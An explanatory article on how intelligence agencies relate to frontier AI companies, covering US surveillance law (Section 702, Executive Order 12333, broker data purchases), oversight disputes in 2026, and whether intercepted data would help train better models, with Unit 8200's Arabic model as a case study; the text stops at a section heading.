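# Intelligence agencies, their data and their responses to frontier AI

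## What do intelligence agencies have that AI companies lack, and what do they need from them?

Intelligence agencies are government bodies that gather information about foreign states, organisations and people, usually without their knowledge, and turn it into advice for political leaders and armed forces. Some also protect their own government's communications or run secret operations abroad. Much of the work is reading, such as sorting and translating intercepted messages, spotting the one that matters, and finding weaknesses in other people's software. AI models now do many of these tasks well, and private companies, not governments, build the most capable models. The agencies therefore depend on outsiders for a technology central to their work, while the companies own models that foreign spies want to steal and their own government may want to control. Most of the public record of dealings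 between intelligence agencies and AI companies is American.

### The agencies

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the American specialist in signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted phone calls, emails, radar pulses and other electronic signals. Most traffic worth reading is encrypted, meaning it is scrambled so that only someone with the right key can read it. The NSA therefore breaks codes, and it also makes them. According to NSA's *Mission & Combat Support*, the agency both collects foreign signals intelligence and does cybersecurity work, which includes protecting military communications and supplying the codes for American weapons. These two jobs are in constant conflict, because a flaw in a widely used cipher gives the NSA a way into foreign networks but also leaves American ones open to attack. The agency belongs to the Department of War (until recently the Department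 of Defense) and sends analysts to the front lines. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of military personnel, civilians and contractors work at its compound in Fort Meade, Maryland.

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) relies more on people. It says it collects and analyses foreign intelligence, and conducts covert action when the president directs it to. Covert action means trying to influence events abroad while hiding the American government's role. One CIA directorate recruits and runs human sources, and another builds the technology that supports them.

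The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sits above both. Congress created it after the commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 found that the agencies had left gaps in the country's defences. The director heads a community of 18 organisations, as ODNI explains, and oversees the intelligence budget and serves as the president's principal adviser on intelligence. The office mostly coordinates the agencies' work rather than collecting intelligence itself. Its current director, Jay Clayton, took on a second job in October 2026, when President Trump chose him to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" coordinating federal work on AI, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports.

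The Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) is Britain's counterpart to the NSA. A UK government guide to national security says it focuses on how to access, analyse and occasionally disrupt the communications of Britain's adversaries. GCHQ also includes the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps British businesses and citizens defend themselves. By law, GCHQ may use its interception powers only for national security, against serious crime, or for the country's economic well-being where people abroad threaten or affect it.

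China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) combines jobs that the United States divides among several agencies. *Redesigning state security* (Joske and Jeon, 2025) describes a civilian service that spies abroad, hunts foreign spies at home, watches dissidents and has a long record of hacking, much of it by provincial departments. A few of its bureaus have police powers. *Counter-Espionage and State Security* (Greitens, 2025) finds that the ministry has become more visible under Xi Jinping, and apparently more influential.

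All five bodies work under classification, the system by which a government marks information as secret and decides who may see it. American officials use three levels, defined by the harm a leak could do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. To see a file, a reader needs both a security clearance and a work reason. The most sensitive material, including much signals intelligence, is held in separate compartments, each with its own list of approved readers. Agencies keep classified data on networks with no connection to the public internet, so an NSA analyst cannot paste an intercepted message into a commercial chatbot. A model can process this data only if a copy of the model is installed on government machines.

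### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Making one takes data, computing power and skilled people, and the product is a very large file of numbers called the model's weights.

Training starts with text, which software splits into tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next token, then shifts each weight slightly to make that token more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of reasoning. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and reward it for responses that people prefer or that pass a computer's check, such as a correct proof or a program that runs.

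A common rule of thumb gives the cost of the first stage:

computing operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

The six comes from roughly two operations per weight to make each prediction and four to work out the correction. For example, training a model with 1 trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens of text takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would take almost 10,000 years to do this, and 100,000 such chips would take about five weeks. Frontier training therefore needs large buildings and a large electricity supply. Skilled people also matter at every step, because choosing the data, designing the rewards and keeping so many chips working together are all hard, and much of the know-how is unpublished.

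Once a model is trained, anyone with a copy of its weights and enough chips can run it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the three American companies at the centre of dealings with the agencies in December 2026, keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access to the models over the internet. Other developers publish "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and modify. The main foreign competitors are Chinese.

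The word "access" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify who controls the weights. In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference that "we want access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* points out that this could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a version inside a government environment, or receiving a model to test the security of classified networks. If the agency uses the company's service, the company can see that it is a customer and can cut it off. A copy on government machines is harder to withdraw, though the agency still needs the company for the next version.

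### What each side holds

Unlike AI companies, intelligence agencies have legal powers to collect people's private messages. AI companies train largely on public, licensed or specially made material, and a company that intercepted strangers' email would be committing a crime. Section 702, an American law, lets agencies make American providers hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. Agencies also buy phone locations and browsing records from data brokers.

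Secrecy is another advantage. A government can classify a project's budget and purpose and prosecute people who reveal them. Companies also keep secrets, such as unreleased models, but their employees can resign and join a competitor. Secrecy also makes it harder for agencies to recruit. American security clearances go almost entirely to citizens and require long background checks, which excludes many good AI researchers regardless of pay.

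Code-breaking used to be a fairly clear advantage of the agencies over AI companies. VandeHei still places much of the world's most advanced code-breaking at Fort Meade. But Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described improved attacks that the company's researchers had found using one of its models. One attack significantly weakens HAWK, a method for signing digital messages that was designed to withstand quantum computers. The other works on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use.

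A more serious disclosure followed on December 5, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the findings to the government and did not consider them an immediate threat to the public. In this case, the companies gave the government knowledge about breaking codes. Nobody outside the NSA can tell how much of it the agency already knew, since it would have had good reason to keep such weaknesses secret.

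The companies have the models, most of the computing power for training them and most of the people who know how to do it. No public count exists of the AI chips or researchers inside the agencies, so the last two points are judgements. They are fairly safe ones, because an agency with a comparable model of its own would have less reason to press for access to the companies' models, as agencies now do quite openly. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, argued in the summer of 2026 that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach and that "we have to move fast". The agencies do have some of the relevant talent. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to probe the top models for dangerous abilities.

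Dependence on AI companies has already caused trouble for one intelligence agency. In June 2026, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, an advanced Anthropic model, during a dispute between the company and the administration, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The administration later lifted the restrictions responsible.

In return, the companies need help defending themselves against foreign intelligence services, which a firm with a few thousand employees is poorly placed to do alone. *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) quotes an NSA statement that these services are targeting the American labs' "models, research, and people". The companies also want to know how far their Chinese competitors have got, which is the kind of information intelligence agencies exist to collect.

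### Seven responses open to an agency

An agency facing a powerful technology in private hands can:

- use the companies' models, by buying or borrowing access for intelligence work;
- test them, if possible before release, for abilities such as hacking;
- protect them, by helping the companies keep out foreign spies, which may include telling them secrets;
- restrict them, by asking or ordering a company to hold back a model or stop a line of research;
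- compel them, by using the law to make a company hand over a model, alter it or work for the government;
- build its own, by training a frontier model inside government, openly or in secret;
- steal a foreign rival's, by copying the weights of another country's model or the research behind it.

Agencies can combine these options, and evidence of varying quality suggests that American agencies combined at least the first four in 2026. The options differ in how much control they give and how long it lasts. Using a company's model is quick, but the company decides what to build next and may set conditions. An agency can get a copy of today's weights by compulsion or theft, but the weights will lose much of their value as better models appear, and neither method provides researchers willing to build the successor. An agency that builds its own model has full control of it, but it must first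 assemble the chips and people it currently lacks.

### Four grades of evidence

Intelligence agencies hide much of what they do, so readers need to know where each claim about them comes from. The evidence falls into four grades, starting with the strongest.

Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, developers may voluntarily give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Defense One notes that the order explicitly prohibits a mandatory licensing system. The published text establishes what officials may do, but their actions can differ. VandeHei writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, in an arrangement "like a secret regulatory regime".

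On-the-record statements by officials rank next. A named person or agency is accountable for the words, but has also chosen them carefully. VandeHei reported on December 6 that the administration had asked the labs to pause their work on the mathematics behind encryption. Two days later the NSA responded that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) accurately presents this as the agency pushing back on the reports. But *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. An official could request a pause in one branch of mathematics and still sincerely believe that technology in general was advancing at full speed. Signed company statements also belong in this grade,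 and their wording calls for the same caution.

Reporting from unnamed sources is weaker, though it is often the only way a secret programme becomes public. Its reliability depends heavily on how many sources there were and how close they were to the events. The Washington Post reported on December 8 that the CIA was giving leading AI companies secret briefings on China's AI work. TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026) attributes confirmation of the programme to one current and two former officials. Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026) quotes the Post and adds no source of its own, so it is not independent confirmation.

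The weakest grade of evidence is inference from outward signs such as budgets, buildings and job advertisements. A new data centre with its own power supply shows that somebody can run many chips, but it shows very little about what they run on them. Joske and Jeon use this method carefully in their study of China's security ministry, and conclude that the ministry has probably created a bureau for data and AI. Part of their evidence is a 2019 recruitment notice from a Beijing research institution that worked on big data and AI and belonged to a national ministry, which the notice didn't name. They argue that this vagueness is typical of a clandestine agency. Their reasoning is sensible, and they have reason to be cautious, because analysts have published at least six conflicting accounts of how the ministry is organised over the past two decades.

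## What data do the agencies hold, and what rules limit its use?

American agencies publish no inventory of their data, but the laws they collect it under give a fair idea of what they hold. Court orders against individual suspects produce the least data, and judges approve every target. Section 702 brings in foreigners' messages from American companies, and judges approve the general rules but not each target. Executive Order 12333 covers interception abroad, and the agencies buy a good deal more data from brokers. Judges have no say over these purchases or most interception abroad.

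These judges sit on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978. The chief justice picks its 11 members from the ordinary federal courts, and they work mostly in secret. To tap a suspect's phone inside the United States, agents must show the court probable cause to believe that the suspect is a foreign power or works for one. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) estimates that individual orders covered 606 targets in 2025, 49 of them Americans. "Americans" here means "U.S. persons", a legal term that also covers permanent residents and most American companies.

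### Section 702, step by step

Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 to counter terrorism and other foreign threats, as Goitein (2026) told the Senate in testimony for the Brennan Center, a legal institute that favours reform. Under the law, agencies no longer needed a separate court order for each foreigner whose messages they wanted from an American company.

Each year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence sign certifications that describe the kinds of intelligence they want. By 2025 these covered foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, for the first time, the drug trade. The court reviews the certifications and the agencies' rules for choosing targets, handling data and searching it, to decide whether they satisfy the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. It doesn't approve individual targets. In February 2025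 the court rejected the drug certification because the NSA and CIA rules should have stated a stricter test for information about Americans. The agencies rewrote the rules, and the court approved them in April.

The two officials can then order companies to cooperate. An email provider hands over the messages in a target's account, while a company that runs internet cables picks out the traffic to and from that account. In 2024 Congress extended the duty to cooperate to almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, but exempted homes, hotels, restaurants and community facilities.

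To start collection, an analyst proposes a "selector", such as a phone number or email address. The analyst must explain in writing why the selector's user appears to be a foreigner outside the United States who is likely to have, receive or send intelligence of a certified kind. The analyst need not suspect the user of anything, so a foreign diplomat can qualify. Only the NSA and the FBI may start collection, and Justice Department lawyers later review every NSA decision. ODNI says Section 702 does not permit bulk collection, because someone has to choose each target. That is correct under the usual definition, but the programme is still very large, with about 350,000 targets.

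The database includes Americans' communications with targets. If a target in Karachi emails a cousin in Chicago, the agency gets both sides of the exchange. Officials call this "incidental" collection, a term that EPIC, a privacy group, puts in quotation marks in its fact sheet *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026). The agency isn't targeting the cousin, but the programme predictably collects the messages of many such people.

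The raw messages go to the NSA, the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center, and each may search only its own holdings. The FBI has by far the smallest holdings. It receives data only on targets relevant to one of its open national security investigations, which were about 3% of all targets in 2025. Agencies generally delete messages after about five years if nobody has found intelligence in them.

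Minimisation rules govern how agencies handle information about Americans before its deletion date. An NSA report on an intercepted call normally uses "a U.S. person" in place of an American's name. Officials who need the name to understand the report can ask for it, which is known as unmasking. The NSA revealed 24,487 identities on request in 2025, almost twice as many as in 2024. ODNI attributes the rise to a single report about foreign attempts to hack American infrastructure. Minimisation rules also let an agency keep an American's message if it has intelligence value, and analysts can search the raw data until its deletion date.

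Those searches are called queries, and none of them needs a judge's approval. Every query must be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence, and the searcher needs a specific factual reason for thinking so. NSA lawyers approve an American's phone number or email address before analysts search the content of messages for it. FBI agents must write down a justification and get a supervisor or lawyer to approve it, and the Justice Department must audit every FBI query about an American within 180 days. Since 2024 the FBI has not been allowed, with narrow exceptions, to search the store purely for evidence of an ordinary crime.

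### How many targets and searches

ODNI publishes the following counts. Metadata means the record of a message, such as who contacted whom and when, without its content.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign targets (estimate) | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |
| Search terms about Americans: NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 |
| Search terms about Americans: FBI (years ending in November) | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |
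| NSA searches about Americans, metadata only | 8,358 | 6,444 | 8,328 |

The number of targets rose by a fifth in 2025, and it has risen every year but one since ODNI began counting. The search figures are harder to interpret because they make the number of people searched for look larger than it is. One American may account for ten search terms, such as a name, a passport number and several email addresses. The FBI also sometimes runs many searches as a batch, and if one of them concerns an American, it counts them all. No count or estimate has ever been published of how many Americans' messages are in the store, the figure that would matter most to the public.

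The FBI's reported searches about Americans fell 94% from 2022 to 2025. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, an official fact sheet, gives the 2022 total as 119,383. Officials credit tighter controls and more cautious agents. But some searches went uncounted. According to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), Justice Department overseers learned in August 2024 that the FBI had a "filtering" tool that let agents search for Americans without recording a reason, getting approval or adding to the count. The department shut the tool down in early 2025.

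Similar tools turned out to be still in use. On March 17, 2026, the surveillance court renewed the programme for a year but objected to tools that the CIA, FBI and NSA had built for their analysts. The ruling is secret, but The New York Times learned of the objection from talking points that the administration had sent to lawmakers (Savage and Barnes, 2026). A person familiar with the ruling told the newspaper that the objection concerned filters for narrowing a broad set of results. An analyst might, for example, call up everything from one foreign target and then filter for a particular American. In practice the analyst has searched for that American, though the system may log only the first step. If the reports are right, the 2025 counts are too low for all three agencies, and no one outside them can say by how much. AI makes the definition of a search more important, because a model can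 summarise a whole set of results without anyone typing a name.

### Collection abroad under Executive Order 12333

Collection under Section 702 depends on American companies. For much of the world's other traffic, the agencies rely on Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and later presidents amended. Under it, the NSA intercepts satellite and radio signals, taps cables overseas and breaks into foreign networks. No court approves the programmes or their foreign targets, but the agencies follow procedures that the attorney general has approved. They cannot use the order to compel a company to help.

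The order permits bulk collection, which means an agency can record everything that passes along a foreign cable and decide later what to read. The best-known examples come from documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked in 2013. Based on those documents, the Washington Post reported that the NSA was gathering nearly five billion records a day on the locations of mobile phones around the world. It also reported that the NSA and GCHQ were copying data that Google and Yahoo sent between their own overseas data centres. Both companies said they had not known about this.

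Americans' messages end up in this store too, because internet companies route and keep data wherever it suits them. An email between two people in Ohio may cross a foreign cable. A 2014 law generally bars agencies from keeping Americans' private messages collected this way for more than five years, but it has broad exceptions, including one for anything encrypted.

President Biden added further limits in 2022 with Executive Order 14086. Agencies must prefer targeted collection where it will work, and may use bulk data only for listed purposes such as countering terrorism, espionage and hacking. As ODNI explains, the order protects foreigners' personal information as well as Americans', and people in qualifying countries can have complaints reviewed independently. These are real constraints, but a president can revoke an executive order without asking Congress. (Britain, by contrast, regulates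 bulk interception by statute, while China's agencies face no comparable outside check.)

ODNI's yearly counts do not include targets or searches under Order 12333, so the amount of data held under that order is unknown. It could well be larger than the amount held under Section 702.

### Data the agencies buy

Phone apps and websites gather data about their users, and brokers combine and resell it. The agencies call what they buy commercially available information. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's past locations from a phone company. The agencies interpret the ruling as applying only when the government compels a company to hand over data, so they believe they can buy data without a warrant. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which serves the military, told Congress in 2021 that it needed no warrant to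 use phone-location data from brokers. It had given its staff permission to search U.S. phone-location data five times in two and a half years.

In a letter that became public in January 2024, the NSA's director confirmed that the agency also bought records of internet connections, including some wholly inside the United States, but not the locations of phones known to be there. Demand Progress, a campaign group, says that Jim Himes, the leading Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, has denied that intelligence agencies buy broker data on Americans. The group calls his denial "demonstrably false", and the NSA's letter supports the group's view.

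In June 2023 ODNI declassified a report by a panel of its advisers on these purchases. The panel found that the agencies were buying a large amount of data and that nobody knew its full extent. It also argued that the old rules no longer made sense. Those rules treat anything on open sale as public information and therefore not very sensitive, but location data can show where almost anyone sleeps, worships or sees a doctor. Removing names does little to protect privacy, since a phone's position overnight often identifies its owner.

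ODNI responded in May 2024 with a policy framework that requires agencies to identify their sensitive purchases, record why they need them, restrict who can see them and report on them each year. Agencies still don't need a warrant to buy the data. The House had voted in April to ban most such purchases without a court order, but the Senate never took up the bill. Since then, the agencies' interest has grown. The Intercept reported in 2025 that ODNI was planning a single online portal where all the agencies could buy and search brokers' data. In 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude to analyse purchased data.

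### The lapse of June 2026

Congress sets an expiry date each time it renews Section 702, so it has to debate the programme regularly. The 2024 renewal ran until April 20, 2026. The White House wanted an extension without changes, and on April 29 the House passed a renewal by 235 votes to 191, according to Rep. Jim Himes's office (2026). That renewal would have lasted three years, but the Senate was not ready to agree, so Congress postponed the deadline twice, the second time by 45 days. Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) reports that the House approved the 45-day extension by 261 votes to 111. Before that vote, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, a persistent critic of the programme, secured a promise from the Senate Intelligence Committee's leaders that the March court ruling would become public.

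President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist who had worked on mortgage policy, to lead ODNI for a short time. Democratic support for renewal collapsed (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). On June 5 a Senate motion to take up the bill failed, with seven Republicans voting against it (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). On June 11 the House failed to pass another short extension (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026). Section 702 expired the next day, and Congress had not renewed it by November 20.

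The agencies can keep collecting until March 17, 2027, because the court's approval of March 17, 2026 lasts a year and existing orders remain valid after the statute behind them expires. After that, the court would have no law under which to approve another year, and the agencies would have to rely on individual orders and Order 12333. Some companies may object sooner. Nextgov's *House passes 3-year FISA 702 extension* (2026) warned in April that a gap between the court's approval and the statute could leave providers unsure of their duties.

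The lapse also removed the requirement that agencies get a court order before targeting an American abroad. That requirement was in Sections 703 and 704, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) notes that Sections 702 to 705 ended together. Order 12333 also restricts such targeting, but it requires approval from the attorney general rather than a judge.

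Supporters of renewal want to act before January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, hopes to attach renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Himes, who is in line to chair the House committee, also wants a quick vote, warning that any bill passed next year will be "a very different 702". Opponents also expect next year's bill to be different, so they prefer to wait. Demand Progress and 26 other groups asked congressional leaders on November 12 to keep surveillance out of the defence bill, according to Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026).

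### Should searching for an American require a warrant?

Most of the argument over renewal is about agents searching messages collected from foreign targets for information on Americans. Reformers object to these searches, though they generally accept that the NSA may read a foreign target's email without a warrant. An agent who wanted to tap an American directly would first need a judge to find probable cause. Critics see the searches as a way around this rule and call them "backdoor searches".

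They also point to past improper searches. The Brennan Center lists searches for protesters of differing politics, members of Congress, journalists and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Most of these cases predate the 2024 rules, so they don't prove that the new rules have failed. The filtering tools are better evidence of failure, because agents used them while the rules were in force.

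In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, one federal district court in New York agreed with the critics and held that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant to search Section 702 data for information about an American, even when the original interception was lawful. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* says that current practice does not meet this standard. But a district court's ruling does not bind other courts, and the surveillance court has continued to approve searches without warrants.

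The agencies reply that a query only searches information the government has already obtained lawfully. They add that queries often help the people searched for. For example, the FBI may want to know whether foreign hackers have discussed an American hospital. It would have no probable cause against the hospital, which is a potential victim and not a suspect. A query can also clear someone. ODNI gives the example of a woman whose name and travel resemble a terrorist's, where a quick query shows that she is someone else. Agents recorded 786 of the FBI's 7,413 search terms in 2025 as mainly protecting the person concerned and 3,934 as relating to people under investigation.

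Supporters also stress the programme's usefulness. House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *One-Page Fact Sheet* (2026) says that it contributes to 63% of the articles in the President's Daily Brief, the summary of intelligence that the president receives. *Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a warrant rule as potentially dangerous and emphasises that the programme is only for reading the communications of foreigners abroad. This describes the targets accurately but omits the Americans who communicate with them. The 63% figure measures the value of the whole programme, and a warrant rule would not affect collection on any of the 350,000 foreign targets. To settle the question, the agencies would need to show how often they have found something important through searches about Americans that a judge would have delayed or refused.

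In April 2026 Rep. Jim Himes proposed a compromise under which the FBI would need a court order to open the results of a search about an American, but not to run the search, with exceptions for urgent threats, according to his office. Many searches find nothing, so judges would have far fewer cases to consider. The hospital example is also less of a problem than it seems, because a victim can consent. But an agent could still learn without a judge's approval whether an American has been in contact with a target, which many reformers consider private in itself. A stricter rule, a warrant amendment, failed in the House in 2024 on a 212 to 212 tie, according to The Record.

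### Who watches the agencies

The surveillance court has the strongest powers. It can narrow or end a programme, and its objections in 2025 and 2026 show that it does not approve programmes automatically. But it usually hears only the government's side, and it relies on the Justice Department to report violations. The government can also contest its rulings. The Western Journal, citing The New York Times, reports that the Justice Department is appealing the limits on filtering tools.

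That ruling is still not public. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the administration to release it by May 15. In a June 3 letter to colleagues, Wyden (2026) said that the administration had refused and that the opinion "describes serious abuses". A 2024 law allows 180 days to review important rulings for release. Baratta's *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (2026) reported in September that the deadline had passed without publication. VPNLab.io's *Senators: US is illegally hiding a secret FISA court ruling* (2026), relaying WIRED, reports that Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff then gave Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the attorney general until November 6 to explain the delay.

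Members of the congressional committees can read the ruling and control the agencies' budgets and legal powers, but they can't easily tell voters what they have learned. Wyden had to put his account of the abuses in a classified letter, which other senators could read only in a secure room. The committees' main leverage is the law's expiry date, but since June they have been negotiating with agencies that can collect for months without a new law.

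The court has little role in collection under Order 12333 and none in data purchases, so outside scrutiny of that data depends on the committees and two weaker kinds of watchdog. The first are inspectors general, who investigate misconduct from inside each agency and report to Congress. In a 2025 review ordered by Congress, the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the FBI's widespread improper searches of a few years earlier had not continued. But an inspector general's independence depends partly on job security, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them across the government, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate anyone.

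The other watchdog is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a five-member independent agency with access to classified programmes. In 2023 its majority recommended requiring court approval to see the results of searches about Americans, but its two Republican members dissented. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democrats, which left one member. The board needs three to take most formal action. It still released a report that September, which ODNI cites as finding that the agencies had successfully updated their policies to comply with Biden's 2022 order.

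## Would secret data let an agency build a better model than the companies?

Intelligence agencies hold private data that no company could lawfully collect, and an agency could gather enough text to rival a company's training set. That text would mainly help a model with intelligence work, such as following a phone call in a local dialect. It would add little to the model's mathematics, programming or general reasoning, so the common belief that whoever has the largest secret store will have the best AI is mostly wrong.

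### A country's phone calls, counted in tokens

Suppose an agency records every phone call in a country of 50 million people. Each person talks for 10 minutes a day, counting only their own words so that no call counts twice. People speak about 150 words a minute, or 200 tokens:

50 million people × 10 minutes × 200 tokens = 100 billion tokens a day

This comes to about 36 trillion tokens a year. The table compares it with estimates for 2024 from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, later updated), a study of how long the supply of public text will last.

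| Text | Trillion tokens |
|---|---|
| Training set of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta | 15 |
| One year of calls in the imaginary country | 36 |
| Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages | 130 |
| All web pages that search engines index | 510 |
| Private messages in chat apps | about 1,000 |
| The whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 |

The larger figures are rough. The range for the indexed web, for example, runs from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

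Only bulk collection reaches this scale. At the same rate per person, the roughly 350,000 foreigners whom American agencies target under Section 702 would produce about a quarter of a trillion tokens a year.

Llama 3 is also an old model now, and the leading companies don't publish the size of their training sets. Villalobos and colleagues found that the largest sets had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. If that growth continued after 2024, the largest would now hold some 60 to 90 trillion tokens, and a year of the imaginary country's calls would equal about half of one such set.

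The case for private data gets stronger as public text runs out, which the study projects will happen between 2026 and 2032. An agency would then have fresh text that its rivals couldn't get. But companies hold private text too. Chat apps and closed platforms such as Facebook each contain about a quadrillion tokens, nearly 30 times the year of calls, so if private data decided the race, Meta would be better placed than the NSA. Adding all this text to the indexed web would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half, because training sets were growing so fast. Companies would also face lawsuits for using it, and encryption keeps many chat messages out of their reach.

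### Why more talk adds little

Most phone calls are about meeting times, prices, health and family news. After a model has trained on a million calls about someone running late, it learns almost nothing from the next million. People generally write down proofs, chemistry and computer code, and publish much of it.

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that developers can use between 10% and 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without significantly harming the model. Even if phone calls were as good as web pages, which is a generous assumption, only 4 to 14 trillion of the 36 trillion tokens would be usable. Companies can also train on their best text several times, which Villalobos and colleagues estimate is as useful as having up to five times as much text.

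An agency also needs enough computing power to benefit from extra data, such as a large store of calls. Under the scaling rule that the study uses, the best amount of training text grows with the square root of the computing power, so doubling the text makes sense only with about four times as much computing power.

Much of the recent progress in AI has come from methods that need no new human text. One is reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for answers that pass a computer's check. Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. Google DeepMind trained AlphaGeometry, which solves geometry problems, entirely on synthetic data. Models can produce a lot of text. By early 2024, OpenAI's were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, more than people in the imaginary country say on the phone.

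Synthetic data works best where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics, programming and games. It is less reliable for ordinary language, and *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) notes that it is hard to make as varied as human writing. A model trained on very little text in a village dialect, for example, can't generate good training data in that dialect.

### Where secret data does help

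Training on intercepts would most clearly help a model learn spoken dialects and slang. Recordings of known people can help it recognise their voices on a bad line. Spy satellites take pictures that differ from anything on the public web, and analysts have spent decades labelling what is in them. An agency could also use its records of which messages experienced staff thought important to train a model to sort new ones.

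An agency can do this without training a frontier model from scratch. It can take a company's model, or an open-weight one, and train it further on a modest amount of secret material. The result could be the best model in the world at understanding smugglers' phone calls, though nearly all its general ability would still come from the work of the company that first trained it.

Training is often the wrong way to give a model facts about particular targets. An agency can instead keep its files in a database and have software fetch the relevant ones when an analyst asks a question. The model reads those files without being trained on them, so its answer can include a message that arrived that morning. Training is more useful for skills, such as understanding the message.

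### Unit 8200's Arabic model

The best-documented attempt to train a language model on intercepted conversations is by Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, which is roughly equivalent to the NSA. In 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and the Israeli outlet Local Call revealed that the unit was training a model on millions of conversations between Palestinians in the occupied territories. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* relies on three Israeli security sources who confirmed the project, and on a public lecture by Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who said he led it.

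Sayedoff said the army set up a team to explore generative AI when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The team made little progress at first. OpenAI refused to give the unit direct access to its model or let it run the model on an offline military system. Sayedoff also said existing models could process only standard Arabic, the language of newspapers and official speeches, not the dialects people speak on the phone. The unit therefore set out to collect all the Arabic data Israel had ever held.

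According to one source, the training set contained 100 billion words, some of them from surveillance of Palestinians. At the usual ratio of tokens to words in English, that is about 130 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of what Meta used to train Llama 3. The imaginary country would produce as much in a day and a half. But little comparable material was available online. A source told +972 Magazine that even a call asking someone to come outside the school was "gold" for training, though it had no value as intelligence.

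The unit had recordings long before it had people who knew how to train a large language model. It got those people after the Hamas attack of October 2023, when Israel called up reservists who worked on language models at technology companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft. Ori Goshen, a co-founder of the Israeli company AI21 Labs, confirmed that some of its employees had worked on the project during their reserve duty. Google said that its employees' reserve duty had no connection to the company, while Meta and Microsoft declined to comment. This is good evidence that secret data is not enough, since the unit needed the companies' expertise to use it.

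The sources said the model would mainly help by processing large amounts of surveillance material quickly and answering questions about specific people. Goshen gave the example of asking whether two people had ever met. The unit was still training the model in the second half of 2024, and +972 Magazine could not establish whether the army had deployed it. No test results are public, so outsiders can't tell whether it handles Palestinian dialects better than a commercial model does.

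Critics object to how the unit got the data and how it may use the model. Zach Campbell, a technology researcher at Human Rights Watch, said the army was taking very personal information from people it did not suspect of any crime to train a tool that could later help establish suspicion. Campbell and Goshen both warned about wrong answers, which could lead to someone's arrest. Nadim Nashif, director of the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh, called the project a grave violation of Palestinians' rights. The army would not answer specific questions, but said that professionals oversee its use of technology through a rigorous process to make intelligence as accurate as possible.

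A common defence of bulk collection is that analysts never look at most of the data. Training a model on that data also weakens this defence, because the model learns from all the calls collected, including those of no interest to analysts.

### The calls on Microsoft's cloud

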